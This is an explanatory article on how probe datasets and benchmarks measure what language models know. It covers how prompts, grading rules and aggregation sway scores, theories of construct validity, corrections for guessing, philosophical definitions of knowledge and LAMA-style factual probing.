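# Measuring what a language model knows through test datasets

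## How a set of questions becomes a claim about knowledge

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. It picks up a good deal of information about the world from the very large collections of writing it is trained on. A user who asks for the capital of Kenya, for example, will usually get Nairobi. People who have to choose between models, build on one or regulate one need to know how much of this information a given model holds. They can't find out by looking at the program itself, because it consists of billions of numbers that aren't labelled with facts.

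Evaluators write questions, collect a model's answers and count the right ones, roughly as schoolteachers do with students. A probe dataset is a curated set of questions or tasks, called items, and people take a model's score on it as evidence of some knowledge or capability. Researchers more often call the set a "benchmark" when they have published it for comparing models. One of the best known is MMLU, which *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced. Its 15,908 multiple-choice questions cover 57 subjects, and students gathered them by hand from free online sources.

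Researchers use the word "probe" in two different senses. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) uses it to mean asking the model a question about a fact and looking at the answer. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) describes a method in which a researcher runs text through a model, records its activations (the numbers its internal layers compute), and trains a second, usually much smaller model to predict a label from them, such as whether a word is a noun. This second model is also called a "probe", and the labelled examples it needs are also called a "probing dataset". A right answer to a question shows that the model can produce the answer, while a successful classifier shows that someone can recover the label from the activations, even though the original model may never use that information. It is simplest to keep "probe" for datasets and to call the small trained model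 an activation classifier.

### From the claim to the number

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 language-model benchmarks and describes each as a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim about the phenomenon. Its example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short free-form answers to word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key.

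Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks and cut the chain more finely. They write the score of a model m as a nest of functions:

S(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

From the inside out, D is the dataset, P is the prompt, I is the procedure that runs the model and collects its output, E is the extraction and scoring of answers, and A is the aggregation into one figure. The model appears only once, and the people who built and ran the test chose everything else. The geography claim shows how many choices that involves.

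An evaluator must first choose which facts to test, and there is no complete list of geographical facts to choose from. *GeoBenchLLM* (Ferreira Rodrigues, Radouane and colleagues, 2026) combines twelve public datasets into a geography benchmark "at a world scale". Six of the seven subsets that test plain geographical knowledge come from two sources, one covering the United States, the United Kingdom, Ireland and Greece, and the other only the United States. Knowing nothing about Central Africa would hardly lower a model's scores on those six. The trivia questions in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) cover every continent, but 4,288 of them concern Europe and 341 concern Africa, so Europe counts more than twelve times as much as Africa in a plain average over questions.

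Each fact then has to become an item, and the same fact can become several. That Paris is the capital of France can become a sentence to complete, a blank to fill, an open question, a choice among four cities, a request to pick the city that is *not* the capital, or a statement to judge true or false. These are the six task formats in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, where a task format is the operation an item demands. They are not equally hard. People can often recognise an answer they could not have produced. The measurement specialist Frary (1988) made this point about spelling tests in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests*, and he saw no theoretical basis for predicting how much this raises a multiple-choice score.

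The prompt is everything the model receives, which includes the test item, instructions, layout and often a few solved examples. Small changes to the material around the item can have large effects. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested the small open model Qwen3-8B on a thousand MMLU questions, placing the same five solved examples before each question and changing only their order between runs. Across five orders, accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%.

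The evaluator also decides how the model may answer, including how long the answer may be. When Verma capped Qwen3-8B's answers to GSM8K at eight tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one), the model scored 0.08% because the cap cut off every answer. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, it scored 93.18%. Berriche and colleagues found a benchmark whose script set a limit of five tokens, but the service hosting OpenAI's GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least sixteen, so every request returned an error message. The grading script searched the error messages for answer letters, found a few by accident and reported a score of 0.3%. With the limit raised to sixteen tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

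Next, a grading rule has to find the final answer in each free-text response and compare it with the key. Verma applied three such rules to the same 1,319 GSM8K responses. Taking the last number in each response gave a score of 90.37%, and taking the number after a set marker gave 87.87%. A looser search for phrases like "the answer is" gave 54.59%, because it kept picking up intermediate sums. In geography, the rule may be a distance. Ferreira Rodrigues and colleagues count a predicted coordinate as right if it falls within a radius they chose around the true location. The best model they tried got 72% of those items right, but that figure depends partly on the radius, since a larger one could only have raised it.

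The last step is to average the results. If x is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score is the sum of the x's divided by the number of items, n. Benchmark designers also have to choose which items count toward n. On one cybersecurity task, Google's Gemma-4 gave answers that the script could read on only two of a thousand items, and both were correct. The benchmark excluded unreadable answers from n, so the score was 100%. Berriche and colleagues note that the score over all thousand items is 0.2%.

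The most extreme of these cases are scoring failures, and an evaluator who reads a sample of the raw answers will catch most of them. Verma scored one model's MMLU answers in four ways and got 77.2%, 75.8%, 75.2% and 21.1%. The last method looked for the answer letter in a position where the model's chat format did not reliably put it. The three sound methods gave scores within two points of each other. In the cybersecurity audit, the choice of extraction rule changed one model's score by 79.7 points, but the median change across the eight affected models was 1.3. A difference of a point or two is easy to miss, yet it is enough to reorder models with similar scores. When Berriche and colleagues reran ten models under one standardised procedure, nine of them moved by at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark.

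### The score and the capability

A test result is an observation, such as that a model got 70 out of 100 items right under particular conditions. The claim that the model "knows geography" is an inference from that result. Knowledge here is a latent capability, a property that people infer from a model's behaviour on items and never observe directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts this with a person's height, which can be measured directly with a tape measure. Psychologists have long had the same problem with intelligence and anxiety, and they call the property a test is meant to measure a "construct". Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argues that a score neither equals the construct nor defines it, and is only one of many possible indicators of it.

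A test score supports a claim about what a model knows only when combined with assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write this as M ∧ A → I, where M is the measurement, A the assumptions and I the inference. The most modest inference is about how the model would perform on new items from the same source. They argue that three assumptions are enough to support it: the test items are independent of the model (for instance, developers did not train it on them), they are independent draws from one population, and there are plenty of them. In an example from Frary, a pupil correctly spells 85 of 100 dictated words. If those words were drawn at random from a spelling list of 1,000, it is reasonable to estimate that the pupil can spell about 850 of the whole list.

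Few probe datasets are random samples, because there is rarely a list of items to draw from. Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed used random sampling, alone or with other methods. Even a perfect random sample would support conclusions only about more items of the same kind. To conclude that the model knows geography, one must also assume that the items cover what people mean by geography and that geographical knowledge produced the answers. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports this interpretation of the score.

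Either of those two suppositions can fail, and Messick gives the standard names for the failures. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out part of the capability. The geography items that cover only four countries are an example. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) contains questions in English about the linguistics of other languages, such as Swahili, and the model answers with a letter or one to three words. A model could do well on these and still write poor Swahili. In cybersecurity, Berriche and colleagues classed more than 95% of the questions in four of their eight benchmarks as tests of knowledge, and hardly any as tests of analysis. One remedy is to narrow the claim. A high score on such a benchmark may be fair evidence of recall about security, but it is little evidence of skill in it.

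Messick's other threat is construct-irrelevant variance, where something besides the capability being tested affects the score. Irrelevant difficulty lowers scores, as when a science exam is so wordy that poor readers fail it. One cybersecurity model scored 0.3% when the grader required an exact match and 80.0% when only the beginning of the answer had to match, a difference due to the grading rule rather than the model's knowledge. Irrelevant easiness raises scores, for example through a clue in the wording or material that some test-takers have seen before. A shortcut is a way of getting items right without using the capability being tested.

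What counts as irrelevant depends on the claim. Messick calls the matter "tricky and contentious" and gives the example of skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which may be a contaminant in a test of mathematical knowledge but belong in a test of what American teachers call mathematical power. Similarly, if a model knows the answer but ignores the requested layout, the layout is irrelevant to a claim about knowledge, though it may be most of what matters to a company that wants to feed the output straight into a database. Messick holds that both threats, testing too little and testing something irrelevant, are present in every assessment. Since one test can be too narrow and too easy at once, a believable score doesn't show that either threat is small.

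### Knowing, guessing and ruling out

Guessing is an irrelevant influence simple enough to put into a formula. Take a test with four options per item, and a model, call it A, that knows the answer to a share k of the items and picks at random among all four options on the rest. Its expected score is

s = k + (1 − k)/4

which rearranges to k = (4s − 1)/3. A score of 70% then implies that A knows 60% of the answers: it gets those right and picks up another 10% by luck.

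School examiners have long used the same reasoning under the name "correction for guessing". In Frary's notation, the corrected score is R − W/(C − 1), where R is the number of right answers, W the number of wrong answers and C the number of options per item. The formula uses the wrong answers to estimate how many right answers were lucky guesses. With four options, guessing produces on average three wrong answers for every right one, so the examiner subtracts one point for every three wrong answers. A student with 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones therefore scores 70 − 30/3 = 60.

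The correction for guessing assumes that a test-taker either knows the answer or has no idea. *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring* (Lord, 1974) calls this assumption "usually totally implausible". Someone who cannot name the capital of Australia can still rule out Paris and Nairobi when the other options are Canberra and Sydney. Suppose model B knows only 40% of the answers, but on every other item it can rule out two wrong options and guesses between the remaining two. Its expected score is 0.40 + 0.60/2, which is again 70%. The correction therefore also assigns B 60%, twenty percentage points more than it knows. Frary considers the name a severe misnomer because the corrected figure does not estimate what the test-taker would have scored if guessing had been impossible.

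A model that knows 55% of the items and can rule out one option on the rest also scores 70%. In general s = k + (1 − k)/m, where m is the number of options still in play, so one observed score cannot determine both k and m. A longer test reduces the effect of luck, but the scores of A and B both still converge on 70%. The correction also leaves the ranking unchanged when every model answers every item because, as Frary notes, it only rescales the scores.

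The ordinary multiple-choice test scores A and B equally, so the evaluator has to ask for a different kind of response to separate them. On open questions, A would score 60% and B 40%, supposing that each model can produce whatever it knows. Elimination scoring puts B ahead instead. It is one of six schemes that *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) took from educational testing and tried on 31 language models. The model lists the options it believes are wrong and earns the fraction of the wrong options it listed, or nothing if it listed the right one. A earns full marks on the 60% it knows and nothing elsewhere, for a total of 60%. B earns full marks on 40% and two thirds of a mark on each remaining question, for a total of 80%. Which model knows more therefore depends on whether the claim is about recalling facts alone or also about partial knowledge.

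Elimination scores are harder to interpret for real models than for A and B. In *Check The Scoreboard*, elimination scoring changed the ranking of models more than rewording the standard prompt did, which suggests that it measures something ordinary accuracy misses. Part of this may be how readily a model eliminates options, rather than what it knows. Meta's Llama 3.1 models tended to eliminate few options, and a low elimination score for such a model could come from missing knowledge or from this tendency.

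## What links a test score to a capability that cannot be observed

GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, is recommended by its creators for probing the "informal reasoning ability" of language models. Suppose a model gets 93% of the problems right. Whether that shows an ability to reason depends on what "reasoning ability" means and how it is connected to the answers. Philosophers and psychologists have given four main accounts of this connection.

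### The capability as the score itself

The simplest account, operationalism, defines reasoning ability as whatever the test measures and nothing more. The physicist Percy Bridgman proposed this view for scientific concepts in general in 1927, writing that a concept "is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism*, 2009). On this view, a model that scores 93% on GSM8K has, by definition, a lot of the ability GSM8K measures, so there is no inference from score to capability that could be wrong.

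Strict operationalism defines a capability by the procedure used to measure it, which becomes a problem when there is a second test. A multiple-choice version of GSM8K would involve different operations, so it would measure a different capability even if it used the same questions. A change in grading would also change the capability. Verma's three rules for finding the final answer gave one set of responses three different scores, the lowest more than 30 points below the other two. A strict operationalist would have to count three capabilities here. They also couldn't call the lowest score a mistake, because they don't recognize a capability separate from the procedure that the score could get wrong.

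An operationalist might try to merge tests whose results agree. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, considered a proposal of this kind, in which researchers could apply what they know about an old test to a new one that predicts its scores. They replied that this works only if the two tests correlate so highly that each has negligible reliable variation of its own. Otherwise researchers must either keep two separate variables or suppose that something common lies behind both. Without such a supposition, even perfect agreement can mean nothing. *Operationism again* gives the example of a thermometer in the mouth and a tape measure around the belly that both read 37.

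Operationalism also leaves out what most people want a score for. A law firm that sees a model described as a strong reasoner wants to know how the model will handle contracts, and it can't learn that from a GSM8K score alone.

### A network of relations

The psychologists Cronbach and Meehl held that a construct gets its meaning from the laws in which it occurs. They called the system of laws a nomological network. The laws may relate observations to each other, constructs to observations, or constructs to each other. They can be statistical tendencies, and at least some must involve things that people can observe. Two different procedures measure the same thing if the network ties both to the same construct. For example, physicists measure the temperature of the sun and the temperature of a gas in a laboratory in different ways, but they call both temperature because one theory covers both.

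Their main example is an imaginary psychological test, X. Scores on X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 means a perfect one.) X might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition. Further studies find a correlation of 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, 0.45 with how tense the students' fraternity brothers think they are, and almost none with social class or career aims. A theory of anxiety predicts this pattern and a theory of ambition doesn't, so the evidence favours the view that X measures anxiety.

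Sometimes the correlations also put limits on how much of a test's variation comes from the construct. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Suppose that a test of creativity correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and that the theory defines creativity as independent of knowledge. Then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the test's reliable variation does not come from creativity, which leaves at most 84% that does. If the test also correlates 0.60 with success at a laboratory puzzle that requires some creativity, then creativity tentatively accounts for at least 0.60², or 36%. An evaluator could do the same calculation for GSM8K and reading comprehension if their theory defined reasoning as independent of reading.

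On this account, a high GSM8K score is evidence of reasoning if GSM8K scores behave as a theory of reasoning predicts. For example, models that do well on GSM8K should also do well on logic puzzles. If they don't, we can't tell from the result alone which of Cronbach and Meehl's three possible explanations is right: the test doesn't measure the construct, the theory is wrong, or the study was a poor one.

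### An argument for each interpretation

Messick, and later the measurement theorist Michael Kane, treated validity as a property of the conclusions people draw from a score. On this view, we can't say whether GSM8K is valid until someone states what they want to conclude from a score or use it for. A score that is good grounds for choosing a model to check children's homework could be poor grounds for choosing one to review contracts.

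Freiesleben and Zezulka describe Kane's approach as a cycle of four steps. The evaluator states the intended inference, lists the conditions under which it would hold, gathers evidence for and against each condition, and narrows the inference to what the evidence supports. Their example is ImageNet, a benchmark in which models sort images into categories. To conclude from ImageNet scores that image classification is improving, the evaluator has to show that the scores carry over to new images from the same source and to other image collections, and that the task represents image classification in general.

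The claim about mathematics and reasoning splits up in the same way. For it to hold, the model would have to do about as well on new problems of the same kind, then on other kinds of mathematics, and success at mathematics would have to be a good indicator of reasoning. An evaluator can check the first step by writing new problems and testing the model on them. For the step from mathematics to reasoning, Kane's procedure requires an account of what reasoning is but does not provide one. Without such an account, an evaluator can conclude only that the model is good at grade-school word problems.

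### A cause behind the scores

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. A mercury thermometer is valid for measuring temperature because heat makes the mercury expand. For GSM8K to measure reasoning ability, language models must have such an ability, and differences in it must cause the differences in their scores. If some models score higher only because they saw more of the problems in training, GSM8K is not a valid measure of reasoning ability, however well its scores correlate with other tests.

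An absurd example shows why someone might insist that a capability must cause the scores on its test. Suppose an evaluator uses the size of a model's file as a measure of its reasoning. If larger models tend to do better at mathematics, logic puzzles and memory tasks, file size will correlate with performance on all three, as a measure of reasoning should. But nobody would accept it as one, because a model's reasoning ability has no effect on the size of its file. Someone who defends networks can reply that file size would also correlate with capabilities unrelated to reasoning, and so would fail as a measure of it. That reply works only if the theory specifies which capabilities are unrelated to reasoning.

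Borsboom and colleagues conclude that validation research should study the processes by which an attribute affects the scores, rather than its relations with other attributes. For a language model, that means studying what happens inside it between reading the problem and giving the answer.

### The case for networks, and how little theory there is

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) argues that Cronbach and Meehl's account suits language models best. Freiesleben objects that the causal account demands too much, since it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, rather than to behave as reasoning people do. Researchers who study models' internal workings have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or facts about Paris. Freiesleben thinks that refusing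 to talk about models' capabilities until researchers find more would discard language that helps people describe and predict what models do.

Freiesleben has nearly the opposite complaint about the argument-based account, which is that it concentrates on what people may do with a score and offers little on what the score measures. It also covers so much, including the ethical consequences of using a test, that it is hard to tell when anyone has established validity. He notes that Kane himself thought inferences about theoretical constructs typically need a nomological network.

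Freiesleben would take the network for reasoning from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities. The theory has three layers: narrow tasks at the bottom, broad capabilities such as reasoning in the middle, and a general factor, often read as general intelligence, at the top. Reasoning is a weighted combination of tasks such as continuing a number sequence, solving a syllogism and planning several steps ahead. It should rise and fall with working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it, and, in his example, be unrelated to emotional intelligence.

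An evaluator who followed this plan would build a benchmark for each task and check that it agrees with independently made benchmarks for the same task. They would then combine the results into a reasoning score and test whether it correlates with working memory but not with emotional intelligence. A mathematics score alone would not be enough, because it covers too few of the tasks. When theory and data conflict, Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because their designers are only beginning to adopt rigorous methods of validation.

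The weak point is the theory, because the only network available to give "reasoning" a meaning describes people. Freiesleben accepts that applying it to language models is a substantial assumption and that reasoning may relate differently to their other capabilities. He cites studies suggesting that models can have high reasoning scores but very low working memory. That could mean that the benchmarks are bad, or that the two capabilities don't go together in models as they do in people. Suspecting the benchmarks first makes sense if the theory has better support than they do, which is true for people but in doubt for language models. An evaluator who changes the network to fit the scores also changes what "reasoning" means. Cronbach and Meehl anticipated this difficulty. They called the definition of a construct "disturbingly loose" when much of its network is missing, and they asked for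 new data to test any revised theory.

Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, finds that few psychologists have used nomological networks to quantify validity as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. Freiesleben expects the work to be easier with language models, because an evaluator can give one model any number of tests, while it is hard to test the same people on many constructs. Those tests should produce many correlations, but evaluators will still need a theory of which correlations to expect, because without one almost any pattern can pass as confirmation.

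Defenders of the causal account can also object that a coherent pattern of correlations doesn't establish a cause. Freiesleben concedes this, but answers that a cause would produce correlations if it existed, and that even without one the pattern gives partial grounds for using words such as "reasoning". Borsboom could accept the first claim, since it makes correlations necessary but not sufficient evidence of a cause. Whether partial grounds are enough depends on how much a reader takes the word to imply.

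Kane's argument-based account has more merit than Freiesleben allows, because an evaluator can already use it. The evaluator can support a claim about grade-school problems and leave the claim about reasoning open until someone has the theory it requires. Freiesleben himself adopts this approach, with Zezulka, for benchmarks that score predictions, and they treat it as complementary to causal accounts like Borsboom's. They take the causal account to be about what exists and Kane's to be about which conclusions the evidence supports.

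### What it takes to say that a model knows

The same problem arises when we say that a model "knows" a single fact. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) takes five definitions of knowledge from philosophy and works out what each would require of a language model. The definitions differ a good deal in how far right and wrong answers could show that a model meets them.

| Philosopher | A model knows a fact if | What scored answers can show |
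|---|---|---|
| Crispin Sartwell | the fact is true and the model believes it as part of a coherent set of beliefs | Whether it is consistent on the consequences that someone tests |
| Robert Nozick | the fact is true, and the model believes it and has a justification | That the answer is right, but not what supports it |
| Timothy Williamson | the fact is in the model's store of knowledge, where knowledge is basic and has no simpler parts | Only that the model gives the answer |
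| Linda Zagzebski | the fact is true and the model believes it purely because it aims at the truth | Very little, because the requirement concerns motive |
| J. L. Austin | the model believes the fact, and this helps it make correct and relevant predictions | A good deal, if the items cover the relevant predictions |

Fierro and colleagues count a model as believing a statement p if it is more confident in p than in the alternatives. Sartwell's definition of knowledge also requires coherence, meaning that the model believes everything that follows from p and nothing that implies not-p. Fierro's team tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on the statement that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that they lay eggs and that mammals don't. The last two answers together imply that platypuses are not mammals, so by Sartwell's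 definition the model didn't know that they are.

The model met two of the other definitions of knowledge. Asked to explain its answer step by step, it listed the features of mammals, matched them to the platypus and noted the exceptions, and Fierro and colleagues accepted this as the kind of justification Nozick requires. They also thought the model met Austin's standard, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is right most of the time. Its failure on Sartwell's definition is less clear than it looks, because everyday generalisations allow for exceptions, and many people who know all about platypuses would still say that mammals don't lay eggs. Fierro and colleagues present the case as a simple illustration and say that a real test should sample many consequences.

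A justified true belief can still be true by luck. In a counterexample of the kind the philosopher Edmund Gettier introduced, John sees a dog in a field, mistakes it for a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, but it is hidden from his view. Zagzebski's definition rules out such cases by taking into account how the person arrived at the belief. A model that picks the right option because of a clue in the wording is in much the same position as John, and its score doesn't show this.

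Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and over a third computer scientists. Zagzebski's definition was the most popular among the philosophers, with 62% agreeing, and 57% of the computer scientists agreed too. It is also among the definitions under which a test score gives the least evidence of knowledge. Fierro and colleagues consider Sartwell's definition close to what most tests of factual knowledge loosely assume. 49% of the philosophers rejected it, while 52% of the computer scientists accepted it. The survey left out the definition's requirement of coherence, however, and this omission may have put some philosophers off. 11% of the philosophers and 34% of the computer scientists said that language models currently know anything at all.

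Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, starts from a weaker notion, the philosopher Martin Davies's account of tacit knowledge. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if an internal structure guides its behaviour in line with the rule, even though nobody could read the rule off by looking inside. Davies set three conditions:

- The inputs and outputs must mean something, as sentences do.
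- Inputs with related meanings must share a property that the system can pick up.
- One internal mechanism must handle all the inputs that involve the same fact.

Suppose two networks both answer "Paris" to every question about where the Eiffel Tower is. One has memorised each question-answer pair separately, while the other uses a common mechanism for all of them. Only the second has tacit knowledge, but it may be impossible to tell them apart by their answers. New questions can help, since a network that has only memorised may fail on wordings it never saw. But a researcher has to intervene on the network to establish that there is a common mechanism. Changing that mechanism should change all the answers about the Eiffel Tower, while changing one memorised pair should change only one answer.

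Davies doubted that neural networks could meet his conditions, because they represent the same word slightly differently in each context. Budding relaxes the requirement of a shared property, asking only that a language model represent similar inputs in similar ways. As evidence for a common mechanism, she cites experiments in which researchers edited a stored fact in an older model, GPT-J. The change mostly carried over to paraphrases and left other facts alone. She calls the evidence preliminary. The edits were imperfect, and a later study found that editing other places in the model worked about as well, which makes it doubtful that the researchers had found where the fact was stored. She also leaves open whether tacit knowledge is knowledge in any stronger sense. Davies, like Borsboom, requires a cause inside the system, so on both accounts a test score alone cannot settle whether a model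 has the capability.

### How benchmark authors justify their tests

Bean and colleagues examined how much of this supporting work benchmark authors do. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, screened those for relevance, leaving 522. A team of 29 experts reviewed these by hand, kept 445 and answered 21 questions about each. The table shows the share of articles with some of the main weaknesses. Several of these figures were calculated by subtracting the reported share from 100%.

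| Weakness | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No definition of what the benchmark measures | 21.8% |
| A contested definition, among those that give one | 47.8% |
| Only artificial tasks | 28.5% |
| Items chosen only because they were readily available | 12.3% |
| An output format that may itself be hard for models | 21.1% |
| No comparison with other benchmarks of something similar | 64.8% |
| No uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 84.0% |
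| No evidence of construct validity | 46.6% |

Only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition (0.782 × 0.522, from the two rows on definitions). This is a problem for every account of validity except operationalism. The lack of comparisons matters most for Cronbach and Meehl's account, because a benchmark that has not been compared with anything is not yet part of a network.

Some of these figures are less reliable than they look. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the articles, and their average agreement was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected from random answers and 1 is complete agreement. Reviewers can check fairly easily whether an article reports a statistical test, but they have to use judgement to decide whether a definition is "contested". The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released outside conferences, which may be better or worse.

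Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Authors should define what they want to measure, measure only that, choose representative items and state the limits of any material they reuse. They should also prepare for test items leaking into training data, use statistics to compare models, analyse the errors and justify the benchmark's validity. The advice to measure only the target bears most directly on claims about capabilities. For example, if a reasoning test also requires world knowledge, Bean and colleagues suggest testing that knowledge separately and adjusting the scores, so that a model doesn't lose marks for reasoning because it lacked a fact.

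Bean and colleagues apply the list to GSM8K. They count in its favour that its creators wrote new problems and compared models over several runs. But the creators attribute the problems' difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and the benchmark doesn't separate the two. Arithmetic errors can also lower a model's score. The creators gave their own model a calculator but didn't include one in the benchmark, so scores may depend on whether the tester provides one. Models also do significantly worse on newly written problems of the same kind, probably because some were trained on the originals. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of grade-school mathematics, but they ask for more clarity when people treat the result as a measure of logical reasoning.

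## Choosing and wording the questions

Much of the research on how to word factual questions uses a probe dataset called LAMA, short for "language model analysis". Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues built it for *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) to find out whether a language model could be used in place of a database of facts. Such a database stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, for example (Dante, born in, Florence). They took most of the triples from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, and wrote one sentence by hand for each relation, such as "[subject] was born in [object]". To test a fact, they filled in the subject and left the object blank.

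The model then ranks about 21,000 candidate words by how probable each is in the blank. The usual score is the share of items on which the right word comes first. Only single words can be answers, so LAMA leaves out any fact whose object is more than one word long.

One item reads "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___", and the right answer is Florence. BERT-large, the larger version of a 2018 Google model trained to fill in blanks, ranked Rome first, then Florence, Naples, Milan and Bologna. Rome and Florence had the same probability after rounding, about 17%, but the item counts as a failure. All five cities are Italian, so the model had learned something relevant, though perhaps only that Conti's name sounds Italian. It also failed an item about the Australian politician Gordon Scholes because it ranked "Labour" first and the answer key had "Labor". Across all the Wikidata facts,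 BERT-large ranked the right word first 32.3% of the time and in the top ten around 60% of the time.

### Why one wording gives a lower bound

A failure on one wording shows little about what a model has stored, because another wording might have produced the right answer. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, give the example of DirectX, a set of Microsoft software tools. BERT completed "DirectX is developed by ___" with "Intel" but "DirectX is created by ___" with "Microsoft".

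Petroni and colleagues had already concluded that a LAMA score is a lower bound on what a model knows. A model can't recall a fact it hasn't stored, so the share of the test's facts that it recalls with a particular prompt is never larger than the share it has stored. If recall is the only way to get an item right, the score equals the share recalled, and every improvement in the prompt brings the score closer to the share stored.

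Jiang and colleagues looked for better prompts in two ways. They searched Wikipedia for sentences that contain both the subject and the object of a known fact, and kept the words that link the two. They also translated prompts into German and back to get paraphrases. They then used a separate set of facts to find which prompts worked best. With no change to the model, BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT, scored 31.1% on LAMA's Wikidata facts with the handwritten prompts, 34.1% with the best single prompt for each relation, and 39.6% with a weighted mix of prompts. It got 52.6% of the facts right with at least one prompt.

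Their largest gain was on religion, where "x who converted to y" scored 60 points higher than the handwritten prompt, "x is affiliated with the y religion". *How to Query Language Models?* (Adolphs, Dhuliawala and Hofmann, 2021) explains that the handwritten prompt calls for an adjective, such as "Islamic", but the answer key contains nouns, such as "Islam". BERT could therefore be marked wrong even when it named the right religion.

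Adolphs and colleagues got a similar improvement by putting ten solved examples of the same relation before each item, which raised BERT-large's score to 44.8%. However, some examples give away the answer. BERT-large's first guess for "Rodmarton is a ___" was "farmer". After the sentence "Nantmor is a village", it gave the correct answer, "village", with a probability of 75.5%.

### How much answers change with the wording

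In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) collected 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, an average of almost nine wordings per relation. Experts checked that the wordings for each relation meant the same thing. The task was easier than LAMA because the model chose only among words that were the right answer to at least one item on that relation. A model's consistency is the share of pairs of wordings for the same fact that get the same answer. A fact with n wordings has n(n − 1)/2 pairs.

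BERT-large was the most consistent model, at 61.1%. It got 48.1% of the facts right with LAMA's original wording, 65.7% with at least one wording and 29.5% with all of them. How to combine the results from several wordings is a separate choice, but it greatly affects the score here. BERT-large correctly completed "Adriaan Pauw was born in", about the Dutch statesman, with "Amsterdam", but it completed "Adriaan Pauw is native to" with "Madagascar", perhaps because writers often use "native to" for plants and animals.

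Consistent answers can still be wrong. BERT-large attributed Yahoo! Messenger to Microsoft in response to three differently worded prompts. A program that always gives the most common answer for each relation is perfectly consistent, but Elazar and colleagues found it was right only 23.1% of the time.

Models much larger and newer than BERT also change their answers when a question is reworded. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models, up to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, on factual questions and mathematics problems. They had a language model paraphrase each question and discarded paraphrases that failed automatic checks for a change of meaning. They also turned off the randomness in the models' word choice so that differences would come from the wording. Paraphrasing typically changed average accuracy by no more than 5 points, because gains on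 some questions offset losses on others. But for up to 23% of questions, the grade on the original wording differed from the most common grade across all the wordings.

A changed grade can mean that the model switched between a wrong answer and no answer, because it could decline to answer the factual questions. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-3.5's grade changed on 21.8% of the questions. The model got 9.1% right with the original wording and 6.8% right by majority across the wordings, so at most 15.9% can have changed to or from "right". The remaining 5.9% or more must have switched between a wrong answer and no answer.

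*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that in multiple-choice tests too, only a minority of models chose the same option for every wording of a question. Scores fell on the reworded questions, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same, as Faghih and colleagues note. A single wording may therefore be good enough to rank models roughly but still be a poor guide to whether a model knows a particular fact.

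### When the lower bound fails

The lower-bound argument rests on the assumption that a model gets an item right only by recalling the fact. Let g be the share of items it gets right in some other way. The score, r + g, exceeds k whenever g exceeds k − r, the share of items whose facts are stored but not recalled with the prompt. On LAMA, g can be large because a few answers are very common. Jiang and colleagues report that always giving the most common answer for each relation scores 22.0%.

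A search for better prompts can increase g instead of r. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, developed a search method called OptiPrompt. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers before processing it, and OptiPrompt adjusts these numbers directly, rather than choosing words, to make the right answers to a set of training facts as probable as possible. With these prompts, BERT-base scored 48.6% on LAMA. The training facts weren't in LAMA, but they came from the same database and shared many patterns with LAMA's facts. For the relation "continent", for example, the answer is Antarctica 72% of the time.

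To measure how much a prompt could learn from such patterns, Zhong and colleagues replaced all of BERT's trained weights with random numbers and ran the search again. This model had stored no facts, so k was zero. OptiPrompt still got 19.9% of the items right, compared with 50.8% for the trained model on the same items. The score is therefore not a lower bound on the share of facts a model knows.

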